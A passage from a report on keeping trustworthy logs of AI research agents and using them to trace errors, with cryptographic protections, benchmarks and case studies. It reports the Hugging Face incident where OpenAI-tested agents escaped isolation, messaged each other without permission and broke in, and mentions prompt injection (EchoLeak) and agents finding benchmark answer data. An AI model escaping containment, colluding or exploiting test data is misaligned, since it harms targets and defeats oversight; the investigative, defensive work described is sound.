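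Message links can also show that matching reports come from a single source. If two subagents both report 30 June, the lead agent may treat the second report as confirmation. A backward search from both reports might end at the same page, last year's call. The search would not show that the university had copied its notice from that call, because the copying happened outside the run.

The links show less about responsibility. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can establish that a subagent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Testing that requires a rerun without the message, and the graph at least shows which message to remove first.

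## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Suppose the deployer's log for 4 May shows that page A gave 30 June as the closing date, but the funder insists that the page has always given 13 June. If the log is right, the funder made the mistake; otherwise, the agent probably did. The deployer both answers for the agent and keeps the log, and every method described so far for tracing an error starts from that log. The applicant therefore needs a reason to trust it other than the deployer's word.

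### Four premises

"The log shows it, so it happened" is an argument with four unstated premises:

1. Each entry was true when its author wrote it.
2. Every relevant event produced an entry.
3. Nobody has changed or removed an entry since.
4. The times in the entries are right.

An entry can be false from the start by accident. If the scaffold logs the full text of page A as "sent to the model" but cuts the text at 20,000 characters before sending it, the entry is wrong, and so is every later judgment that relies on it about what the model overlooked. People or agents can also falsify entries deliberately, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved falsified records.

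Completeness is harder to check, because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. A log with five page openings looks the same whether the agent opened five pages or six. The scaffold may have crashed before it wrote the sixth entry, or a subagent on the provider's servers may have opened the sixth page. A fault in Microsoft's Copilot caused this kind of gap when file reads left no audit entries.

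Later changes include deliberate edits by the deployer's staff, but also storage faults and clean-up scripts that delete too much.

Timestamp errors can make events appear in the wrong order. The agent read page A at 14:02 UTC, which is 15:02 British Summer Time. If the funder edited the page at 14:30 UTC and the scaffold logged local time without naming the time zone, a reader who assumes UTC will wrongly conclude that the agent read the page after the edit.

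### Who wrote the entry

The same event can produce entries by several authors, who observe different parts of it and have different interests.

| Author | Can observe | Cannot observe | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text in its context | The raw file, what the scaffold cut, the real time | Training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced |
| Scaffold | Every request, result and prompt that passes through it | Searches on the provider's servers | The deployer runs it and may have to answer for the error |
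| Gateway outside the agent's reach | Requests and replies that cross the deployer's network | Which part of a page reached the model | Depends on who runs it |
| Provider | Prompts, outputs and its own searches | What the deployer did with the answer | Its model or search tool may be at fault |
| Source's own server | The request, and the file it sent | What the agent made of the file | The publisher may have published the wrong date |

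A gateway is a separate program that all of the agent's network traffic must pass through, running on a machine the agent cannot change. It can read encrypted pages only if the deployer has set it up to decrypt them. Its advantage over the scaffold is greatest when the agent can run code, because such an agent might be able to reach log files on its own machine.

In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, Sharif (2026) bases who writes the records on how well others can verify the agent's identity. At the two lowest of five trust levels, the agent may write its own. From the third level up, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write them because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That argument is reasonable when the concern is tampering by the agent, but much less so when the concern is tampering by a deployer who runs the gateway. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another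 proposal, requires the log's operator to sign each statement, so an agent cannot forge its own trail without the operator's key. The operator could still forge the trail, so the funder would have good reason to ask who the operator is.

### What a second record adds

The funder's web server probably logged the same visit, with the time, the deployer's network address and the size of the file it sent. Its publishing system may also have old versions of page A. If the version that was live at 14:02 on 4 May gives 30 June, the funder's record matches the agent's.

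Suppose 13 June and 30 June seem equally likely at first, and each record shows the true date 95% of the time and the other date 5% of the time. One record showing 30 June makes that date 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as 13 June, a probability of 95%. If a second record also shows 30 June and the two err independently, the odds rise to 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7%. But if someone copied the second record from the first, it would show 30 June whether or not the first was right, so the odds stay at 19 to 1.

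The gain depends on the records having different sources of error. The scaffold and a gateway on the same network may take their time from the same faulty clock. The funder's server has its own clock and software, and the funder has the opposite interest. A saved version with 30 June would be especially persuasive because it contradicts the funder's own claim. Services Australia had a similar reason to examine its own logs when OpenAI reported what its agent had done on the Medicare portal. If the two records disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

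Keeping a second copy of a log does not replace having a second observer record the events. Sharif recommends keeping the same records in two stores, one that staff can search and one that belongs to another party and only accepts additions, and comparing them every hour or day. This would reveal an edit to one store, but not a false entry from the scaffold, because that entry would be in both.

Records from different organisations are also hard to match. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, points out that system logs, tracing tools and permission systems each capture part of an agent's activity but offer no common way to connect a user's intention, the chain of delegation and the resulting actions across organisations. Kühlewind asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, for a session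 towards forming a working group. The IETF's document history shows that the request was declined on 6 July 2026. Without a shared identifier, the deployer and the funder have to match entries by time and network address, which is another reason for them to keep accurate clocks.

### The hash chain

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The logger computes a hash for each entry from the entry and the hash before it:

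h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. In the table, the deployer's log originally shows that page A gave 13 June, which means the agent misread it. In July, someone on the deployer's staff changes the second entry to 30 June to blame the funder. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text on 4 May | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit |
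|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the closing date | h(1) = 4f2a | 4f2a |
| 2 | Page A received, closing date 13 June | h(2) = 91c7 | 5b88 |
| 3 | Answer sent, closing date 30 June | h(3) = d03e | a6f1 |

An auditor who recomputes the hash chain gets 4f2a for the first entry, which matches the log. For the second, the auditor gets 5b88 but the log has 91c7, so that entry has changed. If whoever changed it had also replaced 91c7 with 5b88, the mismatch would move to the third entry, because H(5b88, entry 3) is a6f1 and the log has d03e.

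The editor can then replace d03e with a6f1, so that all three hashes match and the chain looks untouched. A computer can rewrite even a long log this way very quickly, so a chain that only the deployer holds offers no protection against tampering by the deployer.

The deployer therefore has to give the latest hash to another party before any dispute begins. For example, it could print d03e under the answer it sends to the applicant, who can keep the hash without seeing the log. In July the rewritten chain ends in a6f1, so the applicant can see that it is not the same log. To hide the change, the editor would need a different set of entries that also ends in d03e, and with full-length hashes nobody knows how to find one.

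The lodged hash also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 91c7. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but replaying it can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows the last hash, or the number of entries, from somewhere else. Entries that the deployer adds after lodging a hash have no outside protection until it lodges the next one.

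### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a lodged hash, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. If a deployer keeps a single chain for all its users, the auditor of the grant run would have to process thousands of entries about other people. A Merkle tree would let the auditor check the entry without processing those others.

The logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the steps are:

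- a = H(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hashes of the first two entries
- b = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(a, b)

To prove that the second entry belongs to the tree, the deployer gives the applicant the entry, h₁ and b. The applicant hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get a, combines a with b, and compares the result with the lodged root. A log of four entries requires the deployer to supply two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

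A tree of that size would cover 65,536 runs at 16 entries per run. A deployer could build one every night and lodge only the root, and each user could later check their own entries without seeing anyone else's. The proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not that the tree contains every entry it should. The deployer could also build two trees and lodge one root with the applicant and the other with a regulator. The applicant and the regulator would notice only if they compared roots, so it is better to publish the root where everyone can see the same one.

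### Signatures and outside timestamps

To sign an entry, its author computes a signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this text. This protects the log against a storage company or an intruder without the key. But if the deployer holds the key, its staff can edit an entry and sign it again.

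A signature from the funder on the text of page A would settle the dispute, because the deployer couldn't have produced it. Ordinary secure web connections protect a page on its way to the visitor, but they don't give the visitor a signed copy to show to others.

To support the times in the log, the deployer can send a record's hash to a timestamping authority, an outside service that returns the hash and the current time under its own signature. Sharif describes this as independent proof of when a record was created, but it proves only that the record existed by that time. If the deployer invents an entry in July and dates it 4 May, the earliest timestamp it can get is from July. But a 14:09 timestamp doesn't show whether the agent read the page at 14:02 or the day before. This is still useful in the grant case. If the authority stamped the snapshot's hash at 14:09 and the funder edited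 page A at 14:30, the deployer cannot have made the snapshot from the edited page.

The next table compares these protections with a second, independent record.

| Protection | Entries true | Log complete | Entries unchanged | Times right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the deployer | No | No | Only against people who cannot rewrite the rest | No |
| Chain hash or Merkle root lodged elsewhere | No | No | Yes, from the moment of lodging | Latest possible time, if the other party noted it |
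| Signature | No, but shows whose key signed | No | Yes, except against holders of the key | No |
| Outside timestamp | No | No | Yes, for whatever it covers | Latest possible time |
| Independent second record | Can expose false entries | Can expose gaps | Can expose changes | Can expose clock errors |

Cryptography therefore secures the premise that nobody has changed the entries, and part of the premise about times. It does not ensure that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the scaffold wrote a false account of page A at 14:02, the log can still pass every check.

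Attestation goes a little further, with a machine supplying signed evidence about the software it is running. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes using it as evidence of a record's origin, together with a transparency service, a register that makes it impossible to deny later that a record existed. If someone has reviewed the logging software, attestation can show that the reviewed version was running on 4 May, but not that the reviewer found every fault.

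### The IETF draft on agent audit trails

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that may be cited only as work in progress. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI submitted the first version in March 2026 and labelled it as intended for the standards track. In June the IETF's page listed it as an individual draft with no stream (the route to official publication) and no intended status, so it was one person's proposal and not an IETF standard. A second version followed on 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it sooner.

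Each record in the format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. No later record holds the hash of the last one, so a change to it would go unnoticed without a signature or an outside copy. A closing record holds a hash that covers the rest of the run, and the deployer can store that hash elsewhere.

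The first version had no rule about who writes a record or whether they do so before or after the action. People who built software on it pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards could follow the format and still give no evidence that a check had blocked anything. In the second version, a record of a refusal must exist before the action would have taken place. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a record of permission must also exist before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

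Each record has a label for whether it was written before or after the action, but the hash chain cannot confirm the label, because a program could write the record after the action and still label it "before". An outside timestamp combined with another party's log could confirm it. If an authority stamped the permission at 14:02:05 and the funder's server received the request at 14:02:07, the permission came first, as long as both clocks are right.

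The format's main drawback for provenance is that it bars raw inputs and outputs from the records to protect privacy. The record of the visit to page A would contain the fetching tool's name, a hash of its parameters (which include the page's address), and a hash of the reply. A reader could not learn the address or the closing date from the trail. The draft requires deployers that need the raw data to keep it in a separate store, linked by the record's identifier. For a provenance log, that store would hold most of the evidence, and it needs its own backups.

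### The design by Ojewale and colleagues

Ojewale and colleagues propose a design with three layers. In the first, small programs called emitters report events from training, deployment and use, and people record approvals and exceptions in the same form. The second layer stores the events in a log that only accepts additions, with a hash chain and, if needed, a signature for each writer or organisation. The third lets auditors verify the chain, filter events by model or deployment, and export part of the log with its hashes.

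Their proof of concept is a small Python library. It writes each event as one line in a file and computes a SHA-256 hash from the event and the previous hash. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is. For requests to a live model, the library logs hashes, response times and an optional short preview, so it too would need a separate store for the text of page A. It does not cover encryption or access control.

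Their idea of signed pointers, meant for organisations that will not share their logs, is more useful for the grant case. An organisation publishes a signed reference to an event in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model's version and a hash of the relevant file. A search provider could give the deployer such a pointer for each set of results. The deployer still could not read the results, but if the provider later disclosed them to an investigator, the hash would show whether they were the originals.

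Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that such a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so finding what caused the wrong date would still require removal tests.

### How rarely agent systems report such protection

Wang and colleagues classify traces as merely logged, tamper-evident or attested. Their main comparison of systems has 27 rows, and the published descriptions did not establish tamper-evident or attested traces in any of them. PROV-AGENT is among the systems whose descriptions mention neither property. As described, these systems write traces to a log that the agent's operator could edit, shorten or reorder.

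The finding is based on what developers report, and some may protect their logs without mentioning it, although they would have had good reason to mention it. The survey found its 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, a method that could easily miss commercial audit products. Nobody outside the team checked how its members classified the systems.

Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting a trace's structure (its steps, links and order) might be enough. This would expose deletions without revealing what the agent read. They also warn against treating attestation as evidence of correctness. If a model wrongly judges that page A supports "30 June", a protected log will still contain that error.

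### Whether ordinary research needs this

A reasonable objection is that all this is excessive for someone who asks an agent for a closing date. Most errors in such tasks come from misread pages and old sources, and nobody has a motive to forge the log. Wang and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they consider an ordinary log adequate for debugging, where the people who read the trace also produced it. A signature on her own records does little to help an engineer find out why the agent chose 30 June. Snapshots and a complete list of what entered the context are much more useful to her, so a deployer with a limited budget should pay for those first.

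The objection is weaker once the applicant complains, because whoever reads the log and whoever keeps it are then on opposite sides. Basic protection also adds little delay. Sharif's own figures, given without details of the tests, are about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign each record and 50 to 200 milliseconds for an outside timestamp. The grant run had 15 model and tool calls, so signing a record for each and timestamping the last hash would take less than a quarter of a second. A deployer can skip the individual signatures and deposit one root per night for all its users.

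Attested hardware and a gateway under someone else's control are a much bigger commitment and make more sense for agents that move money or change medical records. Lodging a root hash every night is worthwhile even for ordinary research, because the deployer cannot know in May which run someone will dispute in July. A hash lodged in July shows only what the log contained then, so it cannot show whether the May entries had already been changed.

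## Finding the cause of a wrong or harmful result

Finding the cause of an error takes investigation even when the log is complete and unaltered. The log of the grant run may hold 20 snippets, five pages and every prompt, but someone at the deployer has to work out which of them led to "30 June". The deployer needs to know this before it can decide whether to change its model, repair its scaffold or call the funder.

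### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues take their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's last action to working conditions and the organisation's practices. For agents, they sort the possible causes into three groups.

- System factors are the developer's choices that stay the same from one run to the next, such as training data, training method, system prompt and scaffold.
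- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular run, such as the wording of the task, the state of the tools and the quality of the pages the agent finds.
- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent does with its inputs. They are closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors bring them about.

Cognitive errors can occur in observation (the grant agent overlooks the line with the closing date), understanding (it takes the date for referees' letters as the closing date), decision-making (it answers from a snippet without opening the funder's page) or action execution (it finds the right date but enters the wrong one in a calendar). Ezell and colleagues apply these terms only to visible behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

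One incident often needs labels from several groups. If the forum thread contained a planted instruction, the post would be a contextual factor, a scaffold that passed the post on unscreened would be a system factor, and following the instruction would be a cognitive error. The possible remedies differ by label. The deployer could block the site or add a filter, and the provider could train the model to give less weight to instructions on web pages.

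The framework matches 18 kinds of information to the factors they help to test. Change logs and records from the scaffold's components help with system factors, while the user's request, page text and tool errors help with contextual factors. The model's written reasoning, its outputs and the timestamps help with all three kinds of factor. For research agents, the matching is too narrow because it ties page text only to contextual factors. An investigator also needs the text of page A to check whether "30 June" is a misreading of the closing date.

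An investigation without enough information may not identify the cognitive error. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could lead the agent to disclose private data after someone sent a malicious email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify the hidden instructions and a gap in the scaffold's filters from public advisories, but they could not establish whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the model's inputs and reasoning to tell which had happened, and even then the written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its output.

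### What to report and what to keep

Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues divide it between the incident report and the records that developers and deployers keep and hand over on request.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
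| System | Exact model and system version, harmless settings, links to public documentation | Training and design documents, change logs, and secure access to the model in severe cases |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, whether it needs a login | Each attempted action, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access |

A report on the grant case could include the snapshot of page A, which is public, and leave out the applicant's request if it described an unpublished project. For tools, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of the public documentation from the time of the incident.

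This division works only if someone outside the company is allowed to see the stored records and knows how to read them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for sharing such records between organisations, and they warn that regulators may lack technical expertise. Companies also face a legal risk, because a detailed account of an error could later be used against them.

### Records that test the six explanations

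The table matches the six explanations for the grant applicant's wrong date with the records that would test them.

| Explanation | Records needed | What would confirm it | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A cited page was wrong | Snapshots of A and B, the funder's decision | A snapshot gives 30 June as the closing date, although the funder had set 13 June | Neither snapshot gives 30 June as the closing date |
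| 2. The agent misread the page | Text of A as the model received it, reruns | The text gives 30 June for something else, and the answer changes when that date changes | The text gives 30 June as the closing date, or does not contain it |
| 3. The page changed afterwards | Snapshot of A, the funder's edit history | The snapshot gives 30 June, and the funder moved the deadline after the visit | The snapshot already gives 13 June |
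| 4. The date came from an uncited page or snippet | Everything in the context, reruns | The answer changes when the date in that text changes | No uncited text contains 30 June |
| 5. A page carried a prompt injection | Every source as the agent received it, reruns | A text tells agents to give 30 June, and the date disappears without that text | No text contains such an instruction |
| 6. The date came from training | Complete context, reruns | No text contains 30 June, but the model gives it | Reruns give 30 June only when a source contains it |

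The deployer cannot confirm the first or third explanation from its own log, because both depend on when the funder chose the 13 June date. Training is the hardest explanation to rule out completely, since a model may have learned the same date that a page contains.

### From the wrong date to its cause

Suppose the deployer has all these records in July and can still run the same model version. The findings below are invented, like the rest of the case.

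1. The investigator checks the log against the hash that the deployer lodged with an outside party on the night of 4 May. They match, so nobody has edited the entries since then.
2. She opens the snapshots of the cited pages. Page A gives 13 June for applications and 30 June for referees' letters. Page B gives no exact date and refers readers to the funder. This excludes the first and third explanations.
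3. She searches the final context for 30 June, including forms such as "30/06", and finds it on page A and on page D, last year's call. She also reads the forum thread and the other texts for instructions to agents and finds none, which excludes a prompt injection.
4. She repeats the final step 20 times for each change she wants to test. With nothing changed, 17 runs give 30 June and three give 13 June. Without page D, 16 still give 30 June. When she replaces 30 June with 27 June on page A only, 16 runs answer 27 June, three answer 13 June and one answers 30 June. The model is therefore taking its date mainly from page A's entry for referees' letters.
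5. She compares the raw file of page A with the extracted text and finds that the extraction software separated the dates in the page's table from their labels. She puts each date back beside its label and repeats the step, and 19 of 20 runs give 13 June.

The cause is a fault in the scaffold (a system factor) that led to an error of understanding. The deployer should repair the extraction step. A stronger model might have guessed the right pairing more often, but the fault would have remained. The deployer can also search forward for other answers that used tables from the same software version.

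The cause of the answer of 4 May is still slightly uncertain, because one run gave the date 30 June even after the change to page A. That date must have come from page D or from training.

### If some of the records are missing

The next table shows how far the same investigation would get with less.

| Explanation | Links only | Cited pages only | Full log, model withdrawn | Full log and reruns |
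|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cited page wrong | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2. Misreading | Open | Open | Open | Very likely |
| 3. Later change | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 4. Uncited source | Open | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| 5. Prompt injection | Open | Open | Excluded | Excluded |
| 6. Training | Open | Open | Open | Unlikely |

With only links, the investigator would open page A in July and see two dates. She might well suspect a misreading, but the funder could have rewritten the page in June. If the funder let her see the page's edit history, she could rule out the first and third explanations, but not the other four.

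With copies of only the two cited pages, she could still rule out the same two explanations without the funder's help, but she could not check the forum thread for an instruction or find the old date on page D. If the deployer had kept page A only as a raw file, she would also miss the extraction fault, which would keep causing errors.

If the provider had withdrawn the model, the full log would still show that the dates were jumbled and that there was no planted instruction. But 30 June appears on both page A and page D, and the log alone cannot show which page the model drew on, if either. She could test a successor model, but its results might not hold for the model that wrote the answer. The deployer would still have good reason to repair the extraction software, but it could not tell the applicant with the same confidence that faulty extraction caused the error.

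### The footnote in Concord v. Anthropic

A wrong reference can sometimes be explained from very little evidence. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic of misusing song lyrics to train its model Claude. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, cited an article from *The American Statistician* in an expert declaration of 30 April 2025. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the footnote, which named two authors and a title that did not belong to any real article. The publishers raised this at a hearing on 13 May, suspecting an AI hallucination. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, one of Anthropic's lawyers pulled up the declaration and suggested that the study might be real and only the authors' names wrong.

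Two days later Ivana Dukanovic, of the law firm Latham & Watkins, gave Anthropic's explanation in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). In a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she wrote that an associate at the firm had found the article through a Google search. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Dukanovic then asked Claude for a properly formatted legal citation. According to Fortune (2025), Claude's version had the right link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false title and authors. The link led to Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke's article on confidence intervals for rare events.

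The link was the most important record. Anyone could follow it to confirm that the footnote cited a real article, without trusting Anthropic's lawyers. The lawyers also explained how the false names got into the footnote, and a saved copy of the prompt and Claude's reply would have let the publishers check that explanation too. In *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected to the phrase "an honest citation mistake" and pointed out that nobody disputed the hallucination.

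Despite the explanation, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the issue serious and struck part of the declaration, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration*, which reposts her order. ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes her finding that the error "undermines the overall credibility" of Chen's written testimony.

Counsel also told the court that Chen had testified from what she already knew about margins of error, and that the associate had looked for the article as possible additional support. So even a correct footnote would have cited an article that supported her statement but was not the basis for it, as with the citations that models attach after writing an answer.

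### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte Australia to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review ran from December 2024 to June 2025. According to a news digest, *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, the published report contained made-up academic references and an invented quotation from the Federal Court. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney had flagged more than a dozen references to nonexistent works.

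The official notices show when the text changed, but not which references were false or how they got into the report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that a version of 26 September replaced the report of 4 July, with "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department by letter. DEWR replaced the September version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections. To find the changes, a reader would have to compare the current file with a saved copy of the July one.

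According to the news digest, the revised report also discloses the use of GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Knowing the model narrows down the cause only slightly. It could have written a reference from its training or garbled a genuine one, as Claude did in the Concord case. The correct link showed which had happened in Chen's footnote, but a reference to a work that does not exist has no source to trace. A log that paired every reference with a copy of the cited work would have exposed the invented works before publication, because they would have had no copy.

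### How well people and models find the faulty step

The investigator of the grant run had to examine only one final step, but longer runs can contain a hundred steps by several agents. Researchers have tested how reliably people and language models can identify the step that went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the step that caused a failure as the earliest decisive error in the run. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would turn the failure into a success. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions.

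Three experts needed about 84 hours to label these failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. When an agent had used a browser, they had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Snapshots of the pages would have made those visits unnecessary and removed the risk that a page had changed since the agent saw it.

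Models did much worse. GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once. Its best method for finding the exact step was to go through the log one step at a time, and this worked in only 14.2% of cases. Both figures are averages over two groups of systems, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

*TRAIL*, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), sets a harder task, in which a model must find every error in a trace and give its location and type. The data are 148 traces with 841 errors, in a format based on OpenTelemetry, and people took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate each trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on traces from research questions and 5.0% on traces from software repair. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

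The table gives the main results, including those from 2026.

| Benchmark | Data | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failures | Exact step | 14.2% in 2025, 52.7% in 2026 |
| TRAIL | 148 traces, 841 errors | Location and type together | 18.3% on research, 5.0% on software |
| TraceElephant | 220 failures | Exact step | 30.3% from the trace, 33.3% with reruns |
| Who&When Pro | 300 of its text failures | Exact step | 80.3% |

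*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its method first links each step to the earlier steps whose content it uses. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and follows their effects forward. Finally, a model chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent missed a film in the table, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method traced the error to the second agent's reading of the table, as the human experts had. On the Who&When cases, GLM-5.2 found the right step 52.7% of the time with this method, compared with 17.9% when it was just shown the whole log.

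The 80.3% on Who&When Pro does not mean that the problem is nearly solved. According to *ReCast* (2026), each run in that benchmark had succeeded until a single error was planted in it. Such an error is probably easier to spot than a natural failure with several mistakes, and GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the planted steps without the new method, when shown the whole log. Even the new method identified the type of error in only 41.0% of cases, and an engineer needs to know the type to fix the error.

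The labels that mark which step caused a failure are also open to doubt. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, without reading anything. In most of those failures the agent had given up, so no single step had made success impossible, and the last step was labeled as the cause by convention. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other data, so their scores are meaningful, but a benchmark should report how much a method improves on the rule.

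Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Suppose a second agent was assigned to check the date and approved 30 June. Zhang and colleagues would pick the earliest decisive error, the misreading. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who built TraceElephant (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026), would pick the failed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. Annotators working independently on their data agreed moderately well on which step was at fault (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and better on which component was (0.72).

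Investigators need to find the cause of an error as well as the step where it first appears. In the grant run, the wrong date first appears in the last model call. An investigator using the last-step rule would have identified that step correctly but would still not have known about the extraction fault.

### Reading logs behind benchmark scores

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators who check only final answers can overrate or underrate an agent. Some web agents found the benchmark's own dataset online, so their high scores did not reflect research skill. In one set of tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A log of the pages an agent opened would expose the first problem, and a log of the grader's inputs and decisions would expose the second.

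The paper's case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. It measured how often an agent solved the same task in all five attempts. The logs showed that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this rate by almost half. They also showed failures that the scores did not reflect and that would probably be catastrophic in real use.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they want to establish before they start reading logs, because this determines how much proof they need. Someone looking for a rare harmful act, such as an agent deleting a database, needs only a few confirmed cases. The search should therefore miss as few cases as possible, since people can remove false alarms by hand. A deployer that wants to know how often its agent misreads dates needs a representative sample of runs and an estimate of how many errors its search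 misses.

### Whether more data buries the cause

Engineers may object that a fuller log makes the cause harder to find, and some benchmark results seem to support this. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods were less accurate on longer logs, with accuracy close to 0% on runs of 93 to 130 steps. Deshpande and colleagues also found lower scores on longer traces, some of which were several million tokens long.

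But these comparisons are between different runs. A longer run has more steps that could be at fault and often involves a harder task, so its log would be difficult to analyse even if the scaffold recorded little. The objection is about recording more detail of the same run, which Chen and colleagues tested directly. They gave a model either the complete traces of their 220 failures or only the agents' outputs, without the agents' inputs or the description of the system. The model found the right step in 30% of cases with complete traces and 17% with outputs alone. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, cannot be reliably explained from its logs.

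This test used three agent systems, and a language model did the reading. A person with only an hour might cope less well with the additional text. That is a reason to read the log selectively rather than to record less. *CoLFA* (2026) traces the hand-overs between agents back from the final result, so the model reads only the steps that contributed to it. In its tests, this method located the faulty step slightly more accurately than the best competing method and processed 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The investigator in the grant case did something similar when she searched the whole context for 30 June and found it in two places.

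## What investigators could establish in the Hugging Face incident

Each failure in those benchmarks happened within a single run, but in July 2026 investigators had to explain an event that involved hundreds of runs at once. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

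These were security evaluations in which the agents had to exploit software flaws, and nobody had asked them to cite anything. But they acted partly on messages from other agents, which are external sources just as web pages are. To explain what an agent did, investigators had to find out whose message it had read.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they trust them.

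### The board and the transcripts

The agents had improvised a message board inside one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from that part of the service, and about 1.2 million began with the letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. They and an OpenAI researcher also checked the other 18.8 million entries and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

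Their other evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI's traces of individual agent runs. Each contains the agent's actions and written reasoning, and many are millions of tokens long. A board entry shows what an agent posted, but not why the agent posted it or who read it. The transcripts can show both if they include the relevant agents.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so someone had to choose which transcripts to hand over. The table compares the first selection with the final set.

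| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300, including the first set |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain | A simple text search for contact with the board |
| Coverage | About 30% of messages about the attack | A bit over 90% of board activity |

Searching for signs of intrusion missed most of the activity. Similarly, a deployer in the grant case that kept only the runs that answered "30 June" could lose the November run that saved the old date. The second search was also easier for outsiders to judge because it did not depend on OpenAI's view of which steps mattered.

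The investigators used the larger set to correct some of their beliefs. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken an agent's name, which they kept seeing on the board, for a phase of a project.

### Matching messages to writers and readers

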